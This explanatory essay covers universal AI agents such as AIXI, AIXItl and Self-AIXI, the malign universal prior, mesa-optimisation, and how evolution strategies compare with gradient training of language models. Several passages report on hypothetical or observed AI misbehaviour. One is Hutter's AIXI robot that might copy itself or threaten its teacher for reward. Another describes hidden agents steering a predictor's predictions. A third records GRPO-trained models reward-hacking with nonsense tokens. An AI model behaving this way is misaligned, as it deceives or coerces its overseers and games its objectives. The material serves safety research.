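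Whole agents do appear in a second version of the formula, in Hutter's 2003 article. In this version AIXI considers every policy p that agrees with its actions so far and gives it the score

Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)) · V(p, q)

where V(p, q) is the future reward that p would collect in environment q. AIXI then takes the next action of the best policy. Hutter shows that this version always chooses the same actions as the one-line formula. Yet it compares complete policies by a single total, exactly as a search for agents does. The difference is that the trials are imaginary. A policy that would send the robot down the stairs gets a low score without any robot having to fall. After one real action and one real observation, AIXI compares the policies again. Demski's chess program combines search and control in the same way.

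Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues say in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023) that AIXI learns a model of its environment but gets its policy purely by planning. It uses the model to calculate the right action.

AIXI maximises reward because Hutter put the sum of rewards into the formula. Experience cannot change this aim, since it changes only the weights of the programs. Reading the formula is therefore enough to know what AIXI aims at, whereas finding out what a bred robot aims at requires examining the robot or its past. A designer can also replace the sum of rewards with something else without changing how the agent learns. Catt and colleagues, for example, mention knowledge-seeking agents, relatives of AIXI that pursue information. So an agent can be an excellent learner without aiming at reward, and AIXI is no evidence that learning by itself produces that aim.

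Knowing AIXI's aim isn't enough to predict its behaviour. In his 2012 article, Hutter imagines a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain let loose in society. He expects it would probably improve itself, and copy itself if it believed the copies would serve its goals. He also raises the possibility that it would manipulate or threaten its teacher for more reward, the simplest case of the worry that such an agent would interfere with its reward. He leaves open whether it would be friendly. Its behaviour also depends heavily on how far ahead it looks. If reward comes only with winning a game of chess, an agent that maximises just the next reward will play very badly.

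### AIXItl, which picks a program to follow

Hutter designed AIXItl so that a computer could run it in principle. Here t is the limit on the computing time a program may use in each cycle, and l is the limit on the program's length. The programs are possible agents rather than possible environments. Given the history, each one outputs an action and an estimate of its own expected future reward.

AIXItl admits a program only if there is a proof that the program's claims never exceed its true expected reward, calculated with AIXI's weights. Without this requirement, it would follow whichever program output the largest number. Before the first cycle, AIXItl writes out every string of symbols up to a fixed length, checks which are valid proofs of this kind, and keeps the corresponding programs if they are short enough. In each cycle, it runs all of these programs on the history so far, sets the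 claim of any that run out of time to zero, and takes the action with the highest claim. It then receives the next observation and reward, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose one program would turn the charger robot left and has a proved claim of 6 points. Another would turn it right and earn 8, but can justify a claim of only 4. A third has an unproved claim of 100. AIXItl excludes the third program and turns left. Hutter proved that no program within the limits, with a short enough proof, can make a higher claim than the one AIXItl follows. As the example shows, this doesn't guarantee the highest reward, and Hutter acknowledges that some good programs may be unable to justify their actions in time.

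He also points out that a program may have to take over a situation that another program created, which can be difficult. The algorithm needs too much computing time for practical use. The time per cycle grows in proportion to t · 2^l, and a length limit of just 100 bits allows about 10^30 programs. Checking the proofs beforehand takes far longer.

AIXItl is thus a search for agents inside an agent that learns. It behaves as a single robot responding to its own experience, but inside it whole agents compete on a single number, and a different one may win in every cycle. The candidates never evolve, because AIXItl lists them all at the start. The winner's motives are as uncertain as a bred robot's, since the proof covers how much reward a program can expect, not what the program is trying to do. But the proof covers every possible history, including those with a staircase, while a bred robot's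 fitness only records how it did in its tests.

Later approximations dropped the competition between agents. MC-AIXI-CTW, which Hutter presented in 2012 as the strongest of them, replaces the infinite set of programs with a manageable family of prediction models and explores possible futures by random sampling. It learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

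### Self-AIXI, which predicts itself

AIXI repeats its planning in every cycle and keeps none of the results. Catt and colleagues designed a variant, Self-AIXI, that also learns its policy. It weights possible environments as AIXI does, and also keeps a second set of weights over policies it might be following. It uses these to predict its own future behaviour. It then estimates how much reward each available action would bring if it carried on as predicted, and takes the action with the highest estimate, without searching for the best plan beyond the next step.

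The two forks, where a left turn and then a right turn earn 1 point each, show how this can work. Suppose Self-AIXI already knows the rewards but gives equal weight to all four policies it might be following. It then expects to turn right at the second fork half the time, so it values left at the first fork at 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and right at 0.5. It turns left, then turns right at the second fork because that earns a point. Only one of the four policies matches these turns, so on the next run Self-AIXI predicts that it will turn right at the second fork and values left at the first fork at 2, which is correct. It finds this value without planning two steps ahead, because it has updated its model of itself to match its improved behaviour.

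Self-AIXI also has a collection of policies, but a policy gains weight by predicting Self-AIXI's actions, whether or not those actions led to reward. Reward matters only when Self-AIXI chooses an action. Self-AIXI is therefore more like the value learner than like an evolutionary algorithm.

Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's if two conditions hold. The first is that Self-AIXI's actual policy is among those it considers. The second is that its shortfall from the best possible result is not much larger after any other action than after the one it would choose. They conjectured that the second condition holds but didn't prove it. In small experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI beat an approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two.

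Later papers address the theorem's assumptions. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) calls some of them unjustified and proves that the agent becomes nearly optimal without them if it occasionally takes a random action. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) addresses the first condition with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. The paper also suggests that Self-AIXI resembles human planning, since people plan without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

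### A prior can make AIXI do almost anything

AIXI has no ancestors and no training, but it does have a prior, the weights it gives to programs before it has observed anything. Shorter programs get more weight, and a program's length depends on the programming language. A language with a one-symbol command for "charger on the left" therefore gives that program a lot of weight. For pure prediction, the choice of language matters little, because switching languages adds at most a constant number of errors. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that an agent that acts can depend heavily on this choice, contrary to what Hutter expected of AIXI in 2003.

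Their main construction is the dogmatic prior. It includes a hypothetical environment that behaves like AIXI's usual mixture of environments as long as the agent follows a given policy, which can be any computable one, such as "always drive to the lamp". After a single departure from the policy, this environment gives zero reward forever, an outcome Leike and Hutter call hell. While AIXI follows the policy, the hypothesis makes the same predictions as the usual mixture, so no observation can count against it. Only a departure could refute it, and AIXI judges that too dangerous to try.

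Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and the prior makes the threatening environment ten times as likely as the usual mixture. If AIXI departs from the policy, it expects to get nothing with probability 10/11, so its expected reward is at most 1/11, or about 0.09. It will therefore stay with any policy with an expected reward above 0.1. In a task that gives a point for each correctly predicted bit, such a prior can keep AIXI on a policy that gets only every third bit right, while random guessing would get half of them right on average. This effect has a limit, because if someone moves the charger and driving to the lamp stops earning reward, AIXI's expectations may fall so low that it has little to lose by trying something else.

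The result is stronger for an AIXI with a finite lifetime. For any policy, some prior makes AIXI follow that policy for its whole life. We therefore can't rule out from behaviour alone that an agent is maximising reward, however foolishly it behaves, because it may have strange beliefs. Knowing that an agent maximises reward also doesn't help much unless we know what it believes about the consequences of its actions.

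Leike and Hutter grant that the languages behind these priors are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring that a short program can translate the language into a standard one leaves open which standard to use. Forcing AIXI to explore more would also help, since the trouble comes from beliefs that it never tests. BayesExp, a variant that does this, performs well in the long run on average whatever the prior, but it has to take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Catt and colleagues cite a result that agents meeting even stricter standards of long-run success are certain to die.

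### Agents among the hypotheses

The dogmatic prior requires someone to choose a peculiar language. In a 2016 blog post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that even an ordinary universal prior may contain hypotheses that make deliberately misleading predictions. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) develops the argument. Some short programs simulate entire universes, because simple laws can produce complex results. In some of these universes, life may evolve and produce intelligent beings with their own aims. These beings might work out that someone elsewhere is using the universal prior to make important decisions. They could then make the part of their universe that serves as the program's output match what that person observes. Once the program had built up a good record, they could change its predictions to influence an important decision.

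How much weight such programs would have depends on their length. To predict the signal from a particular camera, a program that models our universe has to specify the laws of physics and where the camera is, which may take many bits. The rival program has to specify the laws of its own universe and where to read the output, but it doesn't have to specify the camera, because its inhabitants choose which one to imitate. Even if they can't know which camera is being predicted or which part of their world is read as output, they could guess at random, and they will do better than that if reasoning about it helps at all.

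The post *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* questions a basic step of the argument, that the inhabitants could understand the prior well enough to manipulate it while using far less computation than it takes to run it. A reply to the post agrees that their method would have to be more efficient than the procedure that contains it, but argues that this is common, since nearly every problem has both slow and fast solutions.

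Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory of AIXI, used to object on different grounds. Wyeth argued that if an agent reasons correctly from the prior and concludes that it may be inside somebody's simulation, people should take that possibility seriously too, and that it is odd to call the conclusion an attack. In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025), Wyeth reports partly abandoning this objection.

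The argument remains a thought experiment, because nobody can compute the universal prior, and the simple prediction models used in a practical approximation are too small to contain civilisations. But it shows a weakness that AIXI shares with selection. AIXI keeps every program that has predicted correctly, whatever goes on inside it, much as a breeder keeps every robot that scores well. An agent inside one of these programs could not change AIXI's aim, but it could mislead AIXI about which actions bring reward.

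### A player outside the game

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) still calls AIXI the best current understanding of machine intelligence in the limit, but lists serious shortcomings. One is that AIXI's model of the world doesn't include AIXI itself. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating the player. AIXI assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. That assumption fails for a real robot, whose controller is a physical object that a leak from the ceiling can ruin.

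The same gap affects how AIXI models other agents. Its hypotheses are computable environments, and AIXI itself is not computable, so it cannot correctly model a world that contains another AIXI. Self-AIXI has the same problem. It models itself but doesn't treat itself as part of the environment, as Meulemans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. They propose a framework in which an agent can reason about worlds that contain other agents of its own kind.

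Wyeth and Hutter tried the most direct fix. Their "joint AIXI" predicts its own actions and the environment's responses as a single sequence, as if one process had produced both. They proved that for some sequences of actions, this agent would never fully learn even an environment that just repeats each action back to it. The proof needs an adversary to choose the actions, and they don't know whether joint AIXI would choose such actions itself. After a technical correction to its probabilities, it does learn every deterministic computable environment. They have more hope for a version that uses a reflective oracle and belongs to the same class as the environments it considers. That version still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would judge a chance to improve its own program.

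In 2003 Hutter described a more basic problem for a robot with a battery. The robot may work perfectly until its charge is almost gone and then stop for good, before it has a chance to learn that batteries need charging. He concluded that such a robot cannot start from scratch, and in 2012 he wrote that AIXI would need a teacher at first or it would run out of battery. Floreano and Keller's population could lose many robots to flat batteries and still get better at recharging, but an agent that learns only from its own life has to survive a mistake to learn from it.

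## Neural networks in training: search, learning or both

AIXI has only one life in which to learn, but a neural network in training can drain its robot's battery ten thousand times. Somebody recharges the robot, and a separate program adjusts the network's weights. Some people say the network learns from experience, while others say the training program searches for a good network. Both can be right, because they draw the boundary of the agent in different places.

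### Where the agent ends

The charger robot, whose weights engineers froze after training, is a simple case. The network and its training program together were an agent that learned. But if only the finished network counts as the agent, the training program searched through a long series of agents, each a slightly altered copy of the one before, and kept the last.

The mathematics of training is the same on either view, so the choice between them should depend on what we want to predict. To predict what the robot will do when a customer moves the charger, we need to know whether the training program will be running in the customer's house. If it will, the program is part of the agent. To find out which habits the shipped weights contain, it is better to treat training as the network's history, like the ancestry of a bred robot.

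People who use a chatbot usually interact with a network that has finished training. Cohen says in the Hear This Idea interview that ChatGPT's developers supplied rewards during training, and that its users could not enter any as they went along. Most leading systems still keep their weights fixed after training, according to *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026). A company may still collect its users' complaints and train a new version every few months. The company's process as a whole then learns from its users, although the weights of each version stay fixed while they use it.

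A long dispute about future AI also stems from where researchers draw the boundary of the agent. If the agent is the finished network, then training made it much as evolution made humans, and some researchers use human history to predict what training will produce. Others think training is more like a human childhood.

### The case that training resembles evolution

*Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, gives the best-known version of the comparison with evolution. It calls the training algorithm a base optimiser, because it searches for weights that score well. Training may produce a network that follows rules of thumb, or one that does its own searching by considering possible plans and choosing the one that best meets some objective represented inside it. The paper calls this second kind of network a mesa-optimiser. In its analogy, natural selection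 is the base optimiser and humans are the mesa-optimisers, who make plans for goals other than leaving descendants.

One charger robot might turn towards the lamp, while another compares several possible routes and takes the one that ends nearest the lamp. Both dock equally often, but only the second is a mesa-optimiser, and its objective is to reach the lamp, although the engineers rewarded docking. It needn't learn anything while it operates, because a network can search through plans with its weights fixed. The comparison depends only on the outer process evaluating a network by its results, which is true of both breeding and training by gradients.

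Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) proved a closer mathematical connection between the two processes in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*. Gradient descent, the standard way of training networks, follows the slope of the loss, a measure of error, downhill. They studied a procedure that never calculates this slope. It adds a small random number to every weight of a single network and keeps the mutated network unless its loss is higher. They showed that for very small mutations this procedure is equivalent to gradient descent with random noise added, and that averaging over many independent runs removes the noise.

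To see why, suppose a network has two weights, and raising the first reduces the loss twice as fast as raising the second. If a mutation changes the weights by a and b, the procedure keeps it when 2a + b is positive or zero. It keeps a mutation that lowers the second weight only if the mutation raises the first by at least half as much. Because the procedure rejects mutations that would increase the loss, the ones it keeps raise the first weight, on average, by exactly twice as much as the second, which is the direction gradient descent would take.

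Under this strict rule, the average step has length σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ, however steep the slope is, where σ is the typical size of the change to one weight. Whitelam and colleagues also analysed a more tolerant rule, which keeps a worse mutant with probability e^(−βΔU), where ΔU is the rise in loss and β sets how strict the rule is. The average path is then ordinary gradient descent with a step size of βσ²/2, so it takes longer steps where the slope is steeper.

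They checked the result on networks that had to reproduce a sine curve. For a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 weights, the average of 100 runs of the strict procedure was almost exactly the network that gradient descent produced. In another test, which used the tolerant rule, single runs looked little like gradient descent, but the average of 1,000 runs matched it.

This equivalence applies to the average over many runs, but engineers ship the network from one run. In a network with 7,489 weights, the formulas imply that a typical accepted mutation moves the weights about a hundred times as far as it advances them down the slope, so most of each change is sideways. The proof also covers only a single network, with no rivals and no crossover. Whitelam and colleagues say that more elaborate evolutionary methods do not reduce to simple gradient descent, and natural evolution is far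 more elaborate than any of these.

The result also doesn't show what a trained network aims at. If mutation and gradient descent lead to the same weights, they lead to the same aims, so it is harder to infer a network's aims from the name of its training method. Anyone who argues that evolution and gradient training give agents different kinds of aims has to identify a difference between the methods that remains when mutations are small, such as the kind of score or the size of the population.

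### The case that training resembles a lifetime

The AI safety researcher Byrnes (2021) draws the parallel differently in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence, an AI about as capable as people across most mental work). Byrnes compares the human genome to the code that engineers write for training an agent, learning within a lifetime to training, and how an adult thinks and acts to the trained agent's behaviour. Evolution has no counterpart in this comparison, because engineers wrote the code.

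Zador's suggestion that supervised learning could be called "supervised evolution" supports the opposite view, but he and Byrnes both start from how little information a genome can hold. Byrnes compares the human genome, which holds less than a gigabyte, with the more than 100 trillion connections in the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain. He concludes that people must acquire almost all their knowledge during their lives. Gradient training doesn't have this limit because it adjusts every weight directly, so it can give a finished network detailed knowledge of the world, which evolution could not give to a newborn.

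Byrnes sets three conditions that a path to AGI would have to meet to deserve the comparison with evolution:

- An outer algorithm runs an automatic search that finds an inner one.
- The outer algorithm does most of the real design work, so that people look at the result and cannot say how it works.
- The inner algorithm is the AGI by itself, and can answer a hard question without the outer one running.

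Humans meet the third condition, because a person can answer a difficult question without further generations of evolution. Byrnes expects AGI to meet at most two of the three. If engineers design the learning algorithm and an automatic search only tunes a few settings, the second condition fails. If the system has to keep updating its weights to think, the third fails. Byrnes considers the last case likely and compares it to human learning, in which what a person worked out five minutes ago is already part of how they think now.

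Byrnes argues that automated design is worthwhile for things that are hard to write by hand but quick to test. A program that recognises trucks in photographs is far too complicated to write by hand, but it runs in a fraction of a second, so a search can test millions of versions. Learning algorithms rest on a few general principles, which makes them simple enough to write by hand, but they may take weeks to run on expensive hardware. If every trial of a candidate AGI takes months, all the trials in a search will yield at most a few dozen bits of information, which is enough to tune some settings but not to invent an unfamiliar way of learning.

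Another argument is that training would reward a network for what it already knows as well as for its ability to learn. Suppose the outer algorithm has to produce a network that knows a lot and can also teach itself much more. The engineers give the network a biology textbook and a quiz. It can pass by learning from the book, but it can also pass because its weights already contain the biology, and the more it knows at the start, the less it gains from learning. Evolution avoided this problem because a genome is too small to hold the contents of a textbook.

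Readers objected in the comments. One pointed to research in which automatic search had produced learning algorithms, including a 2021 experiment that produced temporal-difference learning, a kind of value learning that people had invented decades earlier. Byrnes replied that the experimenters had deliberately included that method among the options. Byrnes also estimated that the formula the search found contained at most 104 bits of information, and that running it would first require writing thousands of lines of ordinary code.

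GPT-3, then the best-known language model, posed a harder problem. Like other language models, it was a network trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), but it could also do a new task after reading a few examples, with no change to its weights. Several commenters said that training had therefore already produced a learning algorithm that nobody designed. Byrnes partly agreed but doubted that such learning could go far. Someone who takes a job repairing bicycles builds up thousands of connected ideas about chains, gears and what riders feel when something is loose. Byrnes thought a system needs to store such knowledge in its weights to build on it.

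One commenter said the main question was whether an efficient AGI could do without editing its own weights after training. The commenter thought it could, if it had an external memory to read and write and developers retrained it from time to time. The evidence since 2021 has favoured this view. Abdi and colleagues describe chatbots that adapt by keeping notes on their users and using information in their context, and systems built this way are now far more capable than GPT-3. That doesn't refute the whole argument, because people still design the training algorithms. But Byrnes had said that a knowledgeable network that keeps learning with fixed weights was the case where the evolution analogy might work and where objections were most likely.

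Byrnes and some of his critics may disagree less than it appears. One commenter rejected evolution as a picture of how people will build AGI but kept it as an illustration of how a trained system can end up with aims its designers didn't intend. Byrnes was arguing only about how AGI will be built, and he expects serious problems with unintended aims whether or not that process resembles evolution.

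### Why evolution may be a poor guide

Cohen accepts that a training algorithm selects policies, but thinks it will select them far better than evolution did. Evolution is slow, and it could test a heuristic only by putting it into actual people and waiting to see how many children they had. Wanting sex used to be a good enough guide to leaving descendants, and sperm banks are too recent for evolution to have adapted people to them. A training algorithm with a model of the world could simulate a world with sperm banks and contraception, identify the policies that do badly there, and correct them before either exists.

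This reason applies only to some training methods. The common methods for language models score the model's answers to a fixed set of questions and don't generate new imagined worlds. Engineers can add unusual questions, but only ones they think of. Cohen also grants that something irreversible can happen before selection has taken effect, and that a process with long gaps between updates may never produce an agent that tries to maximise its score.

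Some critics of the analogy between evolution and training object that evolution had no fixed score. A trait's fitness measures how strongly current conditions favour it. Dark moths left more offspring when soot covered the trees, and pale moths did so once the air was clean again. Whichever colour spreads has the higher fitness by definition, so "evolution optimised moths for fitness" adds little to the statement that some colours spread. But engineers usually keep the same score throughout training. On this view, people's use of contraception is weak evidence that a network will neglect what its designers rewarded.

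Defenders of the analogy answer that the favoured colour in each period was the one that helped moths survive and breed, so reproduction describes the target better than any colour does. Training conditions can also shift. A program that learns Go by playing against itself may find a trick that wins only until its opponent learns it too. The objection is therefore strongest when both the score and the task stay the same. Floreano and Keller's charging robots had a fixed score in a fixed arena, so they were closer to a neural network in training than to a population of moths.

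### The same language model, trained both ways

Researchers can test part of this dispute by training two copies of a network on the same task, one with reinforcement learning and the other with evolution strategies, which score many slightly and randomly altered copies of the network. Salimans and colleagues did this in 2017 with networks for games and simulated walking. For years, most researchers assumed that evolution strategies could not work for language models, which have billions of weights.

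Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, tested evolution strategies on seven models with between half a billion and eight billion weights. Their main task was Countdown, in which the model uses arithmetic to reach a target number, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. They made only 30 copies with nudged weights in each round, whereas Salimans and colleagues had used about 10,000 with far smaller networks. Each copy always chose its most probable next token, so any difference in score came from the weights rather than from random token choices.

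The main competitor was GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used policy-gradient method. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and GRPO compares each answer's score with the group's average. If two of eight answers are correct and score 1, while the rest score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets a weight of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. GRPO uses that one weight to make every token in the answer more or less likely, so it doesn't distinguish the correct steps in the arithmetic from the incorrect ones.

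Qiu and colleagues found that evolution strategies outperformed reinforcement learning on all seven models. Evolution strategies raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with about 21 for GRPO. In most cases, they matched reinforcement learning's final performance with less than a fifth of the training evaluations. The researchers used the same settings for every evolution run but tuned reinforcement learning separately for each model.

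Abdi and colleagues tested the same evolution strategies code against a different implementation of GRPO, and GRPO did better in seven of eight comparisons. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) then found that evolution strategies again did better with a newer model. The table gives the percentage of Countdown problems each model solved after training.

| Experiment | Model | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
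|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 37.3 | 14.8 |
| Abdi and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 53.0 | 56.4 |
| Qiu and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 16.8 | 14.5 |
| Abdi and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 15.2 | 37.6 |
| Hoy and colleagues | Qwen3, 4 billion weights | 78.6 | 74.5 |

On the Llama model, evolution strategies scored about the same in both experiments, while GRPO's score more than doubled from one to the other. This suggests that much of the disagreement comes from how well each group got GRPO to work. Abdi and colleagues also mention differences in settings and evaluation as possible causes. The scores show that a method that gives each copy a single number as its score can find good values for billions of weights, but they don't support a general ranking of the two methods.

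The weights differ much more than the scores. Hoy and colleagues trained their model on four tasks in a row and measured how far its weights had moved, taking the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. After the first task, the weights had moved 87 under evolution strategies and 1 under GRPO. About 88 per cent of the weights had barely changed under GRPO, compared with 4 per cent under evolution strategies.

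Most of that extra distance was random drift. Hoy and colleagues show that even if the scores of the nudged copies were pure noise, the weights would still move a distance of about √(α²dT/N), where α is the step size, d the number of weights, T the number of rounds and N the number of copies. With their settings (α = 0.00075, d = 4 billion, T = 100, N = 30), this gives 87 after one task and 173 after all four, or 400 rounds. They measured almost exactly these distances, because the useful part of the change was so small beside the drift that it hardly affected the total.

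Even so, the two methods had not found incompatible solutions, because when Hoy and colleagues averaged the weights of the two finished networks in different proportions, accuracy didn't collapse for any mixture they tested. The two sets of changes were in almost unrelated directions, but that is true of nearly any two directions in a space with billions of dimensions.

Drift could still damage abilities that the score doesn't cover. In the experiment by Hoy and colleagues, accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent under evolution strategies and rose to 78.3 under GRPO. On an instruction-following test, however, evolution strategies gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. Abdi and colleagues saw a clearer loss. Their model had nearly stopped improving at Countdown after about 200 rounds, but with further training its accuracy on an older task kept falling, eventually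 to about 10 per cent below its best level.

Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, dispute that large drift must cause forgetting. They found that a small share of larger changes accounted for the gains on the task, and that other abilities mostly survived under suitable training settings. They blame the earlier losses on training for too long on too few examples. The risk here comes from changes that selection doesn't remove because they don't affect the score, unlike in the fruit fly experiment, where the flies became better climbers instead of better learners because climbing affected their score.

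Ba and colleagues also tested letting a model try a problem many times. GRPO usually improved models more on a single try, but evolution strategies did better on average when only one of 16 or 32 tries had to be right. After training on school mathematics, GRPO models did worse than the original model at both 16 and 32 tries in 15 of 18 comparisons. GRPO tends to concentrate probability on answers that already succeed, which can make the model less likely to produce rarer correct approaches.

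Ba and colleagues offer a partial explanation based on the variety among the nudged copies. Suppose one copy solves a problem 90 per cent of the time and another only 10 per cent. With one try each, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.1 × 0.9, or 91 per cent. If a single network succeeds half the time, two tries give it only a 75 per cent chance of at least one success. But engineers ship only the network at the centre, and Ba and colleagues can prove that it keeps the benefit only under certain conditions.

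Scoring whole copies is also convenient when good behaviour depends on several answers at once. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, a 2026 paper, uses evolution strategies to improve the match between a model's answers and its separate reports about what it knows. Neither an answer nor a report is good or bad on its own, so each nudged copy gives both before it receives a single joint score.

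The difference most relevant to safety appeared when Qiu and colleagues trained a model to give short answers. The reward depended only on how close an answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer, not on whether the answer was right. Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced a few nonsensical symbols of the right length. This is reward hacking, getting a high score in a way the designer did not intend. A sufficiently strong penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour prevented it. Evolution strategies reached similar rewards without any such penalty, and Qiu and colleagues saw no hacking.

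This was one model on one task, with four runs for each setting, so it is weak evidence for a general difference. Qiu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference they saw. GRPO chooses tokens with some randomness, so it may produce a single nonsensical symbol, which the reward then makes more likely. Evolution strategies favour weights whose neighbours also score well. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) likewise describes the goal of evolution strategies as the highest average reward across the nudged copies, rather than the highest reward for one network.

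The second reason would protect only against fragile hacks. Suppose a hack earns 10 points in one of five nudged copies and nothing in the rest. Proper answers earn 6 points in every copy. The hack averages 2 points, so evolution strategies favour the proper answers, although a method that scored only the central network might favour the hack. If the hack works in four of the five copies, its average rises to 8, and evolution strategies will favour the hack.

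## Neural networks that keep learning after their weights are fixed

A network with fixed weights can still change its behaviour in response to what it observes, which may include its own past rewards. A search for agents can therefore find an agent that learns, even if nobody designed how it learns.

### Two arms that swap

The writer Gwern Branwen illustrates this with a machine that has two arms, only one of which pays well. Suppose engineers train two networks with a policy gradient. The first has no inputs or memory, so training can change only how often it pulls each arm. The left arm pays, and the network ends up always pulling left. The second network sees its past actions and rewards, and trains on a machine whose arms occasionally swap payoffs. The engineers freeze both networks' weights, and then the arms swap. The first network keeps pulling left, while the second pulls left a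 few times, gets nothing, and switches to the right arm.

More training would correct the first network, but slowly. If the network pulls the right arm only once in a hundred tries, training rarely produces evidence that the right arm is now the better one. The retrained network would also have a fixed preference, so it would fail at the next swap.

How soon should the second network change arms? Suppose the good arm pays 90 per cent of the time and the bad arm 10 per cent, with a 1 per cent chance of a swap before each pull. An ideal learner that knows these figures keeps track of p, the probability that the right arm is now the good one. Before each pull, the chance of another swap changes p to

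q = 0.99p + 0.01(1 − p)

If the learner then pulls left and gets nothing, the probability becomes

0.9q / (0.9q + 0.1(1 − q))

because a failure on the left arm is nine times as likely if the arms have swapped. A learner that was certain about the left arm starts with q = 0.01. One failure raises the probability of a swap to about 8 per cent, a second raises it to 48 per cent, and a third to 89 per cent. The learner changes arms after the third failure. It has no reason to try the right arm earlier out of curiosity, since a pull of either arm gives equally good evidence about which one is good.

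Waiting for three failures in a row keeps the learner from mistaking bad luck for a swap. The chance that the next three pulls all fail is one in a thousand if the arms haven't swapped and 73 per cent if they have, so the learner usually detects a swap within three pulls.

A network could get nearly the same results by following a simple rule of changing arms after three failures in a row. But after two failures, a win and two more failures, for example, the ideal learner is 90 per cent sure of a swap and changes arms, while a network following the rule would wait. Testers need sequences on which the two methods disagree to find out whether a network weighs evidence or merely counts failures.

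### Evolution can choose what an agent learns from

The training program in this example selects for high total reward, not for learning itself. Because the machine keeps changing, networks that respond to recent rewards get higher totals. The essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* compares the outer loop to running a business when the only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. A learner inside the system gets more detailed feedback, but its measure of success may be wrong. The slow outer loop acts as a check by removing learners whose measure leads them to ruin.

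*Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992) describes a simulated world where agents look for plants to eat, avoid carnivores and hide in trees. Each agent has two small neural networks. The evaluation network turns what the agent senses into one number for how good its situation is. Its weights are inherited and stay fixed for life. The action network chooses the agent's moves. Its weights are also inherited, but a learning rule changes them during the agent's life, making a move more likely if the evaluation rose afterwards and less likely if it fell.

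Evolution therefore selects both what the agents do at birth and what they learn from. An agent whose evaluation network assigned a high value to the sight of a carnivore would learn to approach carnivores and would probably leave few descendants.

Ackley and Littman found that populations with both evolution and learning survived to the end of the simulation more often than those with only one. However, they left out many of their settings and gave no survival statistics. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo rebuilt the simulation for *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and ran 4,000 trials of each version, each capped at 2,000 steps. Populations with both lasted 1,075 steps on average, compared with 1,015 for learning alone and 837 for evolution alone.

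Combining learning and evolution again worked best, but evolution alone did worse than networks with fixed random weights (905 steps) and even agents that moved at random (864). Perhaps 2,000 steps are too few for selection to make up for the damage that mutations do. The form of the policy also mattered. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the networks with short lists of adjustable rules, populations survived for 1,149 steps with learning alone, longer than populations using networks with both learning and evolution.

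### Networks trained to learn

The agents in Ackley and Littman's world learned by changing their weights according to a rule that people had written. In 2016 two groups showed that training could also produce the learning procedure. Both used recurrent networks, which pass some of their internal activity from each step to the next, so this activity can serve as a memory while the weights stay fixed.

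Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, gave a recurrent network a new task in each trial and let it play several episodes of it. At every step the network received the last action and reward along with the usual observations. Its internal activity carried over between episodes and reset only when the task changed. Training maximised total reward over the whole trial. As the survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, this objective encourages exploration without a separate reward for it, because what the network finds out in the first episode helps it earn more in later ones.

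One set of tasks used machines with 5, 10 or 50 arms, where each arm had a randomly chosen chance of giving 1 point when pulled. With 5 arms and 10 pulls, the trained network scored 6.7 points on average, slightly more than the 6.6 from the Gittins index, a method that mathematicians designed for such problems. Pulling arms at random scored 5.0. In the hardest setting, with 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network scored 439 points and the Gittins index scored 464.

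Duan and colleagues then trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins index, and it performed as well as the index. This kind of network could therefore carry out the better strategy, but reinforcement learning hadn't found it. An outer loop can produce a worse learner than the network is capable of being.

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, tested whether a network could keep learning after its weights were fixed. They trained a recurrent network on 20,000 two-armed slot machines, with 100 pulls on each. They then fixed the weights by setting the learning rate to zero and gave the network 300 new machines. It still found the better arm, and it outperformed two standard methods, though not the Gittins index. When they repeated the experiment without the reward input, performance fell to chance.

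Without that input, the network could not learn about a new machine, though reward still shaped its weights during training, as with the frozen charger robot. These results come from the best 5 of 100 combinations of training settings, so they show what such training can produce but may not be typical.

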